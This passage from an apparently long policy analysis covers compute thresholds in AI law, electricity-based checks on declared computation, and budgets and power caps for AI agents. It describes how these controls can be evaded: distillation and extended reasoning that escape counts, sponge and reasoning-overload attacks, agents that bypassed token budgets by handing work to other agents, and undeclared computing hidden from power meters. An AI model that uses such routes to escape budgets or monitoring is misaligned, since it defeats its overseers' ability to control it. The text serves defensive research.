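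There is therefore a strong case for counting operations in a hard cap on training and using electricity records to check the operator's figure. This check is coarse, because the estimates for H100s in 16-bit arithmetic range from 69 to 130 GWh and energy per operation also varies with the job, as a later section shows. It would still reveal a large understatement. If an operator reported 10^25 operations on H100s, which should take about 10 GWh, but used 97 GWh for the run, it would have to explain the other 87 GWh.

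### What operators must already disclose

Some of the records for such a check already exist, because governments have begun to require data on the energy use of AI and data centres. These rules have environmental aims, and none of them limits how much an AI system may compute or provides for halting it.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to what a verifier would need. Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, must document both the computation used in training and the model's energy consumption. A regulator could divide the energy by the number of operations and check whether the result is plausible for the chips used. In the H100 example, it would be 3.5 joules per trillion operations. But if a developer doesn't know the model's energy consumption, the Act allows an estimate based on the computing resources used, and such an estimate can't confirm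 the operation count.

Ebert and colleagues point out further gaps. The energy requirement doesn't extend to the Act's separate category of high-risk systems, whose developers need to document only training computation. The Act does not mention the energy that models use in daily operation. A 2025 code of practice asks developers to record the computation used in operation, but they may leave the code and show compliance another way. The documentation goes only to authorities, who must keep it confidential, so independent researchers cannot check it.

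A separate EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, requires data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report sustainability indicators to a central database, which publishes only aggregate numbers. This threshold is low for AI training. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, it corresponds to about 360 H100s, which would need 22 years to perform 10^26 operations. Any single site in the EU that could finish such a run in a reasonable time is therefore well above the threshold. But its reports would include little about the run, because European monitoring focuses on total electricity use and the overhead for cooling and other support, and omits how intensively the chips work, according to the think tank interface.

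Ebert and colleagues compared eleven jurisdictions and found that their energy rules apply mostly to facilities and seldom to models. Only the EU legally requires disclosure of a model's energy use. Japan requires businesses that use more than a set amount of energy, including data centres, to report their consumption and efficiency plans, but the reports do not separate AI from other computing. China sets efficiency standards for data centres without requiring public disclosure. In the United States, a California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data but does not cover energy or computation.

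Ebert and colleagues want developers to publish each AI system's yearly energy use, the number of requests it handles, and how energy use varies between requests. They ask for the request data because outsiders would find it hard to verify the yearly total without it.

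## How is the number set for a large training run?

A limit on training takes effect before anyone can test the finished model, so whoever sets the number must predict what a given amount of computation will produce. In principle, they would choose the ability or risk that should trigger action, estimate the training computation needed to reach it, subtract a margin for error, and revise the number as methods improve. Current laws state their numbers without any such calculation, and much of it would rest on judgement.

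### From an ability to a number

Choosing the risk is a political decision, because no measurement could settle how many deaths or serious injuries should count as catastrophic. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

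Estimating the computation relies on scaling laws, formulas fitted to past training runs. They relate the computation used in training to the model's loss, which is its error when predicting data it has not seen. A common form is

L = E + A × C^(−α),

where L is the loss, C is the number of training operations, E is the error that no amount of computation removes, and A and α are constants fitted to smaller runs. Solving for C gives the computation needed to reach a chosen loss:

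C = (A ÷ (L − E))^(1/α).

Because α is small, a small change in the target changes C a great deal. If α is 0.1, for example, cutting the removable error by another 10 per cent takes 2.9 times the computation. A regulator who slightly misjudges the loss at which a dangerous ability appears will therefore get the number of operations badly wrong.

The link between loss and ability is even looser. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and scores rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Someone extrapolating from the early scores would have had little warning of this rise. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, since a test that gives credit only for exact answers hides gradual improvement.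 They may be right, but that doesn't help a regulator much when an ability becomes useful or dangerous only once the answers are exact.

The margin has to cover errors in the estimate and any progress before the next revision. Suppose a regulator estimates that a dangerous ability appears at 10^27 operations but thinks this could be three times too high. Suppose also that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year and the regulator revises the number every two years. To stay below the danger until the next revision, the threshold would have to be

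10^27 ÷ (3 × 3^2) = 3.7 × 10^25 operations.

A regulator who feared a tenfold error would choose 1.1 × 10^25 instead. With this wider margin, the threshold would cover more harmless models, and there is no formula for how many of those are worth accepting to avoid missing one dangerous model.

The European Commission can change the European Union's threshold itself, through a delegated act. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a rule will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify whether it does.

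### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used a threshold of 10^26. SB 53 uses the same number, as does New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary.

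| Law | Threshold (operations) | What crossing it triggers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Assessing and reducing systemic risks; reporting serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025; Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reporting to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
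| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Publishing a report with each new model; reporting critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report incidents; large developers must also file a disclosure statement | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

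The European Commission has the strongest enforcement powers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. But officials decide whether to use these powers, and keeping a model off the European market doesn't stop a training run elsewhere.

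A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a disclosure statement. This resembles a licence requirement, but the statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. For other breaches, California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. In both states, these larger penalties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

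All these rules depend on figures that developers supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to verify those figures. An authority also can't prepare for a training run if it learns of the run only after it ends. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, proposes that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to the main training run. It also calls for clearer guidance on how certain a developer must be that it will cross the threshold.

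An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to requiring an off switch. The California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, a committee analysis of one version, describes two kinds of covered model: those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and those made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further to adapt it) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training and all copies of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

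SB 1047 would have required the developer to build a means of shutdown and describe the conditions for using it. People would still have decided whether to use it, since crossing 10^26 operations would not itself have triggered a shutdown. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act includes a shutdown duty.

None of these laws makes electricity use a trigger for halting an AI system. Energy plays only a small part in how the EU classifies models. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25 operations, and an annex to the Act lets it use estimated energy consumption, along with cost and training time, as an indication of the computation involved. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document in which the Commission gives lower priority to both the designation criteria and a method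 for estimating energy consumption.

### Proposals for a hard cap

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a paper addressed to the governments at Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, proposes a cap in two tiers. Only a single international institution could train models above a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 operations. Companies training models above a lower "danger threshold" would first have to give regulators evidence that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. The paper gives no figure for the danger threshold.

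Miotti aims to prevent companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The paper gives several reasons for setting the cap at 10^24 operations. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec predicted in 1998 that computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. GPT-4 already scored around the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, and prominent AI developers expected AGI within a few years. Better algorithms were also making models more capable without more computation. The great majority of AI development used far less than 10^24 operations, so the cap would affect few developers.

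These are reasons to stop soon, but they don't justify 10^24 in particular. Moravec compares the speeds of brains and computers, which doesn't give a total amount of computation for training. Exam results show what one model could do, but not how much more computation would make a model dangerous. Miotti describes the figure as a starting point for the institution to revise. The figure is about a hundredth of the computation used in recent frontier training runs, so a developer that lost a model of that size could not lawfully train a replacement.

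*Keep the Future Human* proposes a cap a thousand times higher, at 10^27 operations, because Aguirre wants the cap to prevent superintelligence and would control AGI mostly by other means. Developers would have to report models that use more than 10^25 operations in training or 10^18 operations per second in use. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would be liable for harm even if they were not at fault, unless they qualified for an exemption. One exemption would cover models that use at most a tenth of both caps.

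Aguirre chose 10^27 because it was larger than any training run at the time, and accepts that a better understanding of scaling might justify a higher or lower figure. Like Miotti's cap, the number reflects the state of the industry more than a known point of danger. It is now easier to reach, since Colossus 2 could perform 10^27 operations in about 19 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

The second cap limits a system in use to 10^20 operations per second, the rated speed of about 100,000 H100s. It is included because a model trained within the training cap could still be dangerous if it ran very fast on a huge cluster. Aguirre gives no separate calculation for this figure and also describes it as adjustable.

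Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* set out an unusually broad way of counting the computation used in training. The total includes every computation that could have affected the result, traced back through data preparation and the output of other models to the point where a person significantly changed the input. It excludes computation used to train models that the developer discarded based on human judgement.

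In the main proposal, the cap of 10^27 operations applies to everything that goes into an output, including work done after training. An agent whose model used 9 × 10^26 operations in training would have 10^26 left. If it ran at the maximum permitted speed and kept building on its own earlier notes, it would use them up in a million seconds, or about 12 days. A significant human contribution would restart part of the count, and people would surely argue about what qualified.

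### Why a fixed number ages

Developers need less and less computation to produce a given ability as they improve network designs, training data and training procedures. Suppose an ability takes 10^26 operations when a rule comes into force, and the amount needed falls threefold each year. The last column of the table shows how much computation a developer would have needed in year 0 to match a run of 10^26 operations in a later year.

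| Years since the rule | Operations needed for the ability | Year-0 equivalent of a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^27 |

After about 25 months, a developer could reach the same ability with fewer than 10^25 operations and so stay below the EU's threshold. After four years, a cluster of about 1,200 H100s could do in a month what took 100,000 of them at the start. Many more organisations could afford a cluster of that size, so a regulator would have far more sites to watch.

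The assumed rate is at the low end of the previous section's current estimates, which are roughly three- to fourfold a year. At fourfold, the requirement falls tenfold in 20 months. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites older research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling computation every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the same fall takes two and a half years. These rates are averages, and a single discovery could change the requirement suddenly and by a large amount.

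To keep a particular ability out of reach, a government would therefore have to lower its cap by two thirds to three quarters every year. But most of the pressure on the EU's threshold is to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their companies. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models were likely to pass the 10^25 threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

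The disagreement comes from two different purposes. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models must rise as developers build larger ones, but a threshold tied to a fixed ability must fall as that ability takes less computation to reach. Ansari reports that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, or fourfold a year. Starting from 10^25, a threshold that followed the frontier would reach 1.6 × 10^26 after two years. One that followed a fixed ability, with the required computation falling threefold a year, would drop to 1.1 × 10^24, which is 144 times lower.

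California has largely chosen to let its threshold follow the frontier. The Department of Technology must recommend changes that keep the definition of a frontier model on "foundation models at the frontier". SB 1047's effective compute threshold would have risen even without revision, because the bill also required a training cost above $100 million. Aguirre cites an estimate that the price of a given amount of computing performance falls by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, if 10^26 operations cost $100 million one year, a developer could perform 1.4 × 10^26 for the same sum the next year without being covered by the law. The EU's text provides for updates that reflect "the state of the art" and mentions both algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency, so its threshold could move up or down.

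There is a reasonable case for letting a reporting threshold rise. New abilities usually appear first in the largest models, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that careful developers at the frontier can give others time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. Officials who must examine every model above an old threshold will also have less time for the new ones. This argument doesn't apply to a hard cap. If a government forbids an ability because nobody could control it, the danger grows when developers can reach that ability with less compute.

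### Computation that the count misses

Using more computation after training can also improve a model's answers. Many current models reason at length before they respond, or make several attempts and choose the best. If a model normally uses 10^14 operations to produce an answer and its operator lets it reason a thousand times longer, the answer takes 10^17 operations. The model may then solve problems it could not solve before, even though its training total has not changed.

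Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act count the operations used for this toward their thresholds, along with those of the original run, but they don't count the operations the model uses to reason in daily use. A developer could therefore keep a training run just under 10^26 operations and make up some of the lost capability by having the model reason longer, though it would pay for the extra computation with every answer.

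Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computation used in the original training, but it can add a skill or remove a safeguard. SB 53 counts fine-tuning toward the total, which catches a developer that reaches 10^26 operations in stages. Counting it does little about a short, harmful fine-tuning run, which barely changes the total.

Distillation means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The small model can acquire much of the large one's ability with far less computation in its own training. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, 10^24 to generate training data with it, and 5 × 10^24 to train a small model on that data. The EU counts the small model's training and the generation of artificial training data, for a total of 6 × 10^24, which is below its threshold. Aguirre's method also counts the large model's training, for a total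 of 2.06 × 10^26, about 34 times the EU's figure.

New York's legislature first tried to close this gap in the original RAISE Act, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The amended text has no such clause. If one company does both the training and the distilling, the law still covers it because of its large model. Another company that distils the model through a public service may never come near the threshold, and may have no way of knowing how much computation the first company used.

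Even without distillation, developers can reach different totals for the same work because there is no agreed standard for measuring training computation. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long initial phase in which a model learns from a large body of general data. The EU and California both count more than that, so a model with a published figure of 8 × 10^25 operations may exceed 10^26 once later training is included.

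### A first filter and its alternatives

These weaknesses are less serious if the number only selects models for a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that training computation is currently the most suitable measure for this purpose. It correlates with ability and risk, developers can calculate it before there is a model to test, and outsiders can in principle check it. A threshold of 10^26 operations also spares most universities and small companies, which can't afford runs that large.

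Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* presents the opposing case, that computation is a poor measure of ability, ability is a poor measure of risk, and counting operations has technical problems. Cohere develops AI models and so has an interest in how governments regulate them, but its objections are sound, though limited. The attack on Hugging Face supports the second objection, since the model behind it was an ordinary size for a frontier model.

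A high threshold also misses small, specialised models. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) list narrow models with dangerous abilities among the limits of governing through computation. They still advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, because controls would threaten privacy and burden many harmless users. Executive Order 14110 dealt with one such case by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but this approach works only for dangers that lawmakers can name in advance.

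Testing a model's abilities directly avoids the need for a proxy. The EU AI Act makes ability the legal standard, and the 10^25 figure only creates a presumption that a model meets it. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have supported letting developers rebut that presumption. Aguirre's proposal also sorts systems by how autonomous, general and intelligent they are, with stricter requirements for those strong in all three. But a model can be tested only after much of the computation that a hard cap is meant to prevent. Tests can also miss abilities that users discover later with better instructions or tools.

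SB 53 combines the two methods. The number of operations determines which developers the law covers, and the large ones must then define the abilities that would make a model dangerous, test for them and explain how they will respond. An error in the number does fairly little harm, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some testing and paperwork. Under a hard cap, the same error would end a harmless run, with no later test to correct it.

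A trigger could also apply to the company instead of the model. California and New York already do this in part with their revenue test of $500 million. Revenue is easier to check than training operations, and a rule covering everything a large developer built would include its distilled models and long-running agents. But revenue is a poor measure of what a company is training. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a model above 10^26 operations and still face only the lighter duties. A test based on spending on computing and research would cover that laboratory, but the regulator would need to see the company's accounts, including what it spends through affiliates and cloud providers.

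## How is the number set for a system in daily operation?

An operator that runs similar jobs every day can base a limit on its own records. It measures normal use, decides how many mistaken shutdowns it can tolerate, and sets the limit accordingly. This works well for such jobs but less well for AI agents, which can use several times as much computation on one attempt at a task as on the next.

### From records to a threshold

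Suppose an operator runs 1,000 jobs a day that use an average of 100 kilowatt-hours (kWh) each. The standard deviation, a measure of how far jobs typically fall from the average, is 10 kWh. If use follows a normal distribution (bell curve), 0.135 per cent of healthy jobs will use more than 130 kWh, three standard deviations above the average. A threshold at that level causes about 1.4 false trips a day. At 140 kWh, or four standard deviations, the share falls to 0.003 per cent, or about one false trip a month.

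The higher threshold also misses more faults. If a fault raises a job's average use to 150 kWh, with the same standard deviation, a threshold of 130 kWh misses 2.3 per cent of faulty jobs and one of 140 kWh misses 16 per cent. If halted jobs can restart from a checkpoint and staff can check each one in a few minutes, 1.4 false trips a day may be acceptable in return for catching more faults. If every trip interrupts a service, the operator will probably prefer 140 kWh.

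The operator then adds a margin for errors in the meter. If readings can be 2 per cent too high, the meter may show 142.8 kWh for a job that has used 140 kWh, so the threshold should be about 143 kWh.

A power limit also needs a time delay and a separate level for restoring full speed, because power rises and falls from moment to moment. Suppose a server normally draws 8 kilowatts, with brief peaks of 12. The operator could slow it down only after it has drawn more than 10 kilowatts for a full minute, so that brief peaks don't trigger the limit. A faulty server drawing 12 kilowatts would use only 0.2 kWh during that minute. The operator could then restore full speed only when the draw falls below 9 kilowatts. If the two levels were the same, a server drawing close to 10 kilowatts would keep switching between reduced and full speed.

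Neither setting suits a limit on total energy, because the total never falls. A job that has used up its energy budget can restart only if someone grants it more, so the operator also has to limit how much extra energy the job can receive.

### Why the bell curve fails

Real computing jobs vary far more than those in the example. Zhao, Samsi and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainable Supercomputing for AI*, analysed 123,204 GPU jobs on a research cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The average job ran for 595 minutes, but half of the jobs finished within 145 minutes, and the standard deviation was 1,794 minutes. These running times do not follow a normal distribution, which with the same mean and standard deviation would give 37 per cent of jobs a negative running time.

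A time limit three standard deviations above the average would be about 100 hours. A typical job stuck in a loop could run for 41 times its usual length before the limit stopped it. It would also have stopped the longest job, which ran for 45 days.

Distributions like this are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. Agents' use of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, is also heavy-tailed. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, gave eight models 500 programming problems and ran each model four times on each problem. The largest of the four runs used about twice as many tokens as the smallest on average, and 30 times as many in extreme cases.

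In a second experiment, Smékal (2026, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*) ran one model 2,700 times on five programming tasks, changing the instructions and the amount of reasoning allowed. Among runs with identical settings, the typical spread in cost was a factor of 1.34. If the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve, about two thirds of runs cost between the median divided by 1.34 and the median multiplied by 1.34.

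The table applies that spread to the earlier example, with 1,000 healthy jobs a day and a middle value of 100.

| Threshold | False trips, normal distribution | False trips, agents' spread |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1.4 a day | 185 a day |
| 140 | About one a month | 125 a day |
| 240 | Practically none | 1.4 a day |
| 320 | Practically none | About one a month |

Even these figures are probably too low. With a spread of 1.34, the largest of four runs would be about 1.8 times the smallest, close to the average Bai and colleagues found, but a thirtyfold difference would almost never occur. Some runs therefore lie well outside this distribution, and a threshold of 320 would halt more than one run a month.

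Halting those runs may do little harm. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest, then levelled off. The expensive runs also viewed and edited the same files far more often, which suggests that many of them were repeating work without making progress.

The table also covers only repeated runs of the same task. Across different problems, the one that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. A single threshold high enough for the largest tasks would let a small task waste many tokens, so the operator needs a separate threshold for each kind of task.

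It is hard to know in advance which kind a new task belongs to. Bai and colleagues found that human estimates of difficulty only weakly predicted token use. Of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7 per cent used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models' own forecasts were no better. They were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39.

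A trial run helps more. Smékal used four tasks to learn how instructions and reasoning settings affect cost, then ran the fifth once, for 11 cents. Forecasts of its cost under other settings were typically 36 per cent off, compared with 161 per cent without the trial. Multiplying a forecast by 1.9 covered the average cost in 90 per cent of settings. That margin is enough for planning a budget but too tight for an automatic halt, because even an average run would exceed it in the other 10 per cent of settings.

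The threshold also has to change when the system's settings change. In Smékal's experiment, moving from the lowest to the highest level of reasoning raised the average cost from 12 to 56 cents a run. The spread in cents grew roughly in proportion to the average, so the margin should be a percentage rather than a fixed sum.

### Budgets for agents

Operators can limit an agent's tokens, steps, running time or spending, and each limit stops a different kind of excess. An agent can read a very long document in one step, or take hundreds of small steps that use few tokens. Spending depends on the kind of token as well as the number. In Smékal's runs, the tokens the model wrote made up 2.7 per cent of the total but 51 per cent of the cost. An agent that writes at length can therefore reach a spending limit long before a token limit.

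*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these limits. Its system divides a customer-service task into fixed subtasks and gives each one a token budget calculated from normal runs. The calculation starts from the 95th percentile, the level that 95 per cent of the recorded tasks stay within. The system then adjusts this figure by testing it on tasks left out of the calculation, and adds 2 per cent. This method does not assume that token use follows a bell curve.

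The drawback is that a lower rate of false trips requires a longer record. The adjustment allows for a 5 per cent tail, which requires at least 19 recorded tasks. To set a threshold in the same way, an operator would need 999 records for one false trip in 1,000 jobs, and about 30,000, or a month's work, for one false trip a month in the earlier example.

A gateway between the agent and the model enforces the budget. Before each request, it sets aside enough tokens for the longest possible answer, then returns any unused tokens to the budget afterwards. If the remaining budget can't cover the longest answer, the gateway refuses the request. Unlike jobs under Slurm, the agent therefore can't exceed the limit between readings.

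The gateway also stops a run after 100 model requests, 400 tool uses or 35 minutes. It checks for repeated identical actions and a lack of progress, which would catch some of the circling that Bai and colleagues observed before the budget ran out.

A halted subtask can continue with tokens from a recovery pool, which holds a tenth of the run's total budget. The agent gets at most three recovery attempts per run, and nothing refills the pool. Budgets belong to subtasks, so restarting an agent or handing its work to another agent does not provide a new budget. The OpenAI agents got around their individual budgets by handing over work this way.

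On 127 test tasks without any attack, the limits had little effect on the success rate. One model's rate was 76 per cent with or without them, and another's was 86 per cent with them and 83 per cent without.

The limits mattered more when the researchers tried to make the agents waste tokens. In the most severe test with oversized tool results, token use fell from about 913,000 per task to 211,000, while the success rate fell by 3 percentage points. The unprotected agent had the same limits on steps and running time, so those limits alone did not contain its token use. In another test, which kept adding irrelevant text to the agent's working material, the limits saved only 23 per cent of the tokens and lowered the success rate from 57 to 43 per cent.

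Without the recovery pool, agents under attack completed between 21 and 31 per cent of tasks, depending on the attack. With it, they completed between 55 and 64 per cent, using less than 40 per cent of the pool. An operator may therefore do better with a fairly low threshold and a small, fixed reserve than with a high threshold and no reserve.

All of this assumes that the agent can't reach the gateway or alter its records. The researchers did not test an agent that tried to do either.

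### Power caps on chips

A power cap slows a chip without ending its job, so an operator can set it much closer to normal use than a limit that triggers shutdown. The MIT Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center applies its caps to both training and inference, according to MIT Sloan. Zhao and colleagues measured the effects of a 60 per cent cap on MIT's cluster, where most of the chips were NVIDIA V100s with a maximum of 250 watts.

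The cap had a modest effect on everyday work. Compared with similar uncapped jobs, it lowered the average draw by about 5 watts per chip and the temperature by 2 to 3 degrees Celsius. For jobs that kept their chips busy more than 70 per cent of the time, the saving was 10 to 12 watts. The cap rarely took effect because the average job drew only 70 watts, less than half the limit.

Separate tests with demanding work showed larger effects. The language model in the table, Meta's LLaMA 65B, ran on newer A100 chips.

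| Cap per chip | Work | Loss of speed | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 W | Training three kinds of model | Under 5% | 10–20% |
| 100 W | Training the same models | 30–40% | 40–60% |
| 175 W | Running LLaMA 65B | 5–7% | 22–24% |
| 150 W | Running LLaMA 65B | 15–22% | 33–35% |

Zhao and colleagues consider a cap well chosen if it saves at least 10 per cent of the energy and reduces speed by less than 10 per cent. The 200-watt and 175-watt caps meet both conditions. The savings for a whole cluster could be smaller, because users who notice that their jobs are slower may ask for more chips.

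A power cap can also make the other limits unsuitable. A job that loses 30 to 40 per cent of its speed takes 1.4 to 1.7 times as long. A time limit set at 1.3 times the normal length, based on runs at full power, would halt every job that the 100-watt cap slowed this much. The operator should therefore measure normal use again whenever it changes a cap.

It also matters who can change the cap. According to *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles*, administrators of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can apply a power setting to many machines through a separate management channel, and users can choose a setting when they submit a job. If the settings conflict, NVIDIA's driver software applies the one with the higher priority. A cap meant as a safeguard would need a higher priority than any setting a user could choose. Chips also have built-in controls that slow them when they overheat, which a later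 section covers.

### Inputs that overload a model

Some inputs make a model do far more work than others of the same length, and an attacker can search for them. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes inputs that raised the energy use and response time of language models by a factor of up to about 30. One English-to-German translation model used 28 joules on a normal input and 875 on one of these inputs. Image classifiers, which do almost the same work for every picture, used only 1 to 3 per cent more energy. In a test of Microsoft's Azure translation service, a 50-character input increased the response time from one millisecond to six seconds.

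Limits on the number of requests do little against such inputs, because each request does the damage by itself. Shumailov and colleagues propose that operators measure the energy or time that normal inputs need before they release a model, then set a cut-off above which a request gets an error message. For the German translation model, a cut-off at five times normal use would stop an overloading request at 142 joules and leave plenty of room for ordinary ones. A cut-off would work poorly for a driverless car's vision system, where stopping the computation could itself cause an accident. For that case, the researchers recommend designing for the slowest case and providing a fallback, such as slowing to a stop.

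The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists "unbounded consumption" among the ten main risks for applications built on language models. It recommends limiting the size and rate of requests, setting timeouts, and monitoring for unusual use.

Models that reason at length are harder to protect with a cut-off because their normal use varies so much. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent attacks on them. One, *ReasoningBomb* (2026), made models produce almost 19,000 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as normal requests did. Another made the answers of OpenAI's o3 model more than 2.5 times as long without reducing their accuracy. In the earlier example, a threshold of 320 would stop a typical job under the first attack but would probably miss the second.

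A strict maximum output length still limits the damage. Gu and colleagues point out that many attacks run until they reach the maximum, so the operator's setting largely determines how bad they are. If a normal answer takes 500 tokens, a maximum of 32,000 allows a 64-fold increase, while a maximum of 4,000 allows an eightfold one. Many operators leave the maximum higher than necessary. Of 1,455 public translation models in one study, 1,370 had a maximum of 500 to 600 tokens, far longer than their typical output.

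A limit on each answer is not enough for an agent, which may request hundreds of answers in one task. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) reports an attack that drew agents into long chains of tool use and raised the cost of a query up to 658 times. The agents still completed their tasks, so a user who checked only the result would not have noticed the attack. The tests used simulated tools, and the effect on commercial agents may differ. But the results support a budget for the whole task, like the one Chen and colleagues use, in addition to a limit on each answer.

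A limit on the output of an expensive step comes too late if the step has already done all its work, so Gu and colleagues recommend limiting its input. They describe TrackShield, a defence for software that follows objects through a video. It caps the number of candidate objects at the 99th percentile of normal use. Under attack, this cap alone reduced the tracking time per frame from 140 to 13 milliseconds. TrackShield can also discard objects that appear to be false, but at the most aggressive setting this lowered the accuracy score on normal video from 57 to 15.

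Limits on a shared service can shut out innocent users in the same way. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on a service that handles easy images on the user's device and sends difficult ones to the cloud. One defence limited the total number of cloud requests from users who had not logged in. During a flood of requests from false identities, it cut the delay for the slowest 1 per cent of ordinary requests from 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But it also refused 52 per cent of legitimate requests from users who had not logged in, up from 2.8 per cent.

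### The comparison with industrial safety

Chemical plants and power stations have used automatic trips for decades, and their engineers set the threshold by working down from the point of harm. Suppose a vessel is safe up to a pressure of 10 bar, the sensor can read 0.2 bar too low, and the pressure can rise another 0.3 bar before the valve opens. The trip threshold must then be no higher than 9.5 bar. If the vessel normally runs at 7 bar, that leaves ample room between normal operation and the trip.

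Some industrial practices transfer well to computing. An industrial trip system has its own sensors, separate from those that control the plant, and after a trip the plant stays off until a person resets the system. Engineers often install three sensors and require two to agree before a trip. If each sensor has a one in 1,000 chance of reading too high, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two read too high at once is about three in a million. Three electricity meters would reduce false trips from faulty readings in the same way, but they would not prevent false trips caused by real variation in agents' energy use.

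Some AI safeguards can also be set by working down from a known limit, such as the rated maximum of a data centre's wiring and cooling or a customer's fixed budget. But there is no agreed number of tokens or kilowatt-hours at which an AI system becomes dangerous, and a harmful act can take very little computation, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. An operator guarding against dangerous behaviour can therefore only work up from normal use, and the resulting threshold detects unusual consumption, whether harmful or not.

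An attacker can also adapt to the chosen threshold, unlike the pressure in a vessel. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker could stay below the limit at every step and still overload the system as a whole. If the threshold followed recent use, a patient attacker could push it up by raising consumption a little each week, whereas the vessel's limit would stay at 10 bar even if its usual pressure rose. Chen and colleagues avoid this by calculating budgets only from completed runs whose results they have verified, and by fixing the budgets before the agent goes into service. The operator must then repeat that work whenever the model or its tasks change.

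## How much undeclared computing can an electricity meter rule out?

An operator that wants to catch faults can compare a job's energy use with its own records. An outside verifier has only the operator's declaration of what its chips computed and a reading from an electricity meter. The verifier needs to know how much undeclared computing the chips could have done without raising the reading above what the declared work might explain.

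Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked this out for one GPU, NVIDIA's A100. In the worst case, an electricity meter can't rule out undeclared work equal to 116 per cent of what the GPU could do in the declared number format. In tests, undeclared work equal to 41 per cent of that capacity went undetected. The next section covers whether a meter can show that the computation was training.

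### Why one reading fits many amounts of computation

The calculation starts from an equation for the power a chip draws:

P = r × F + P₀,

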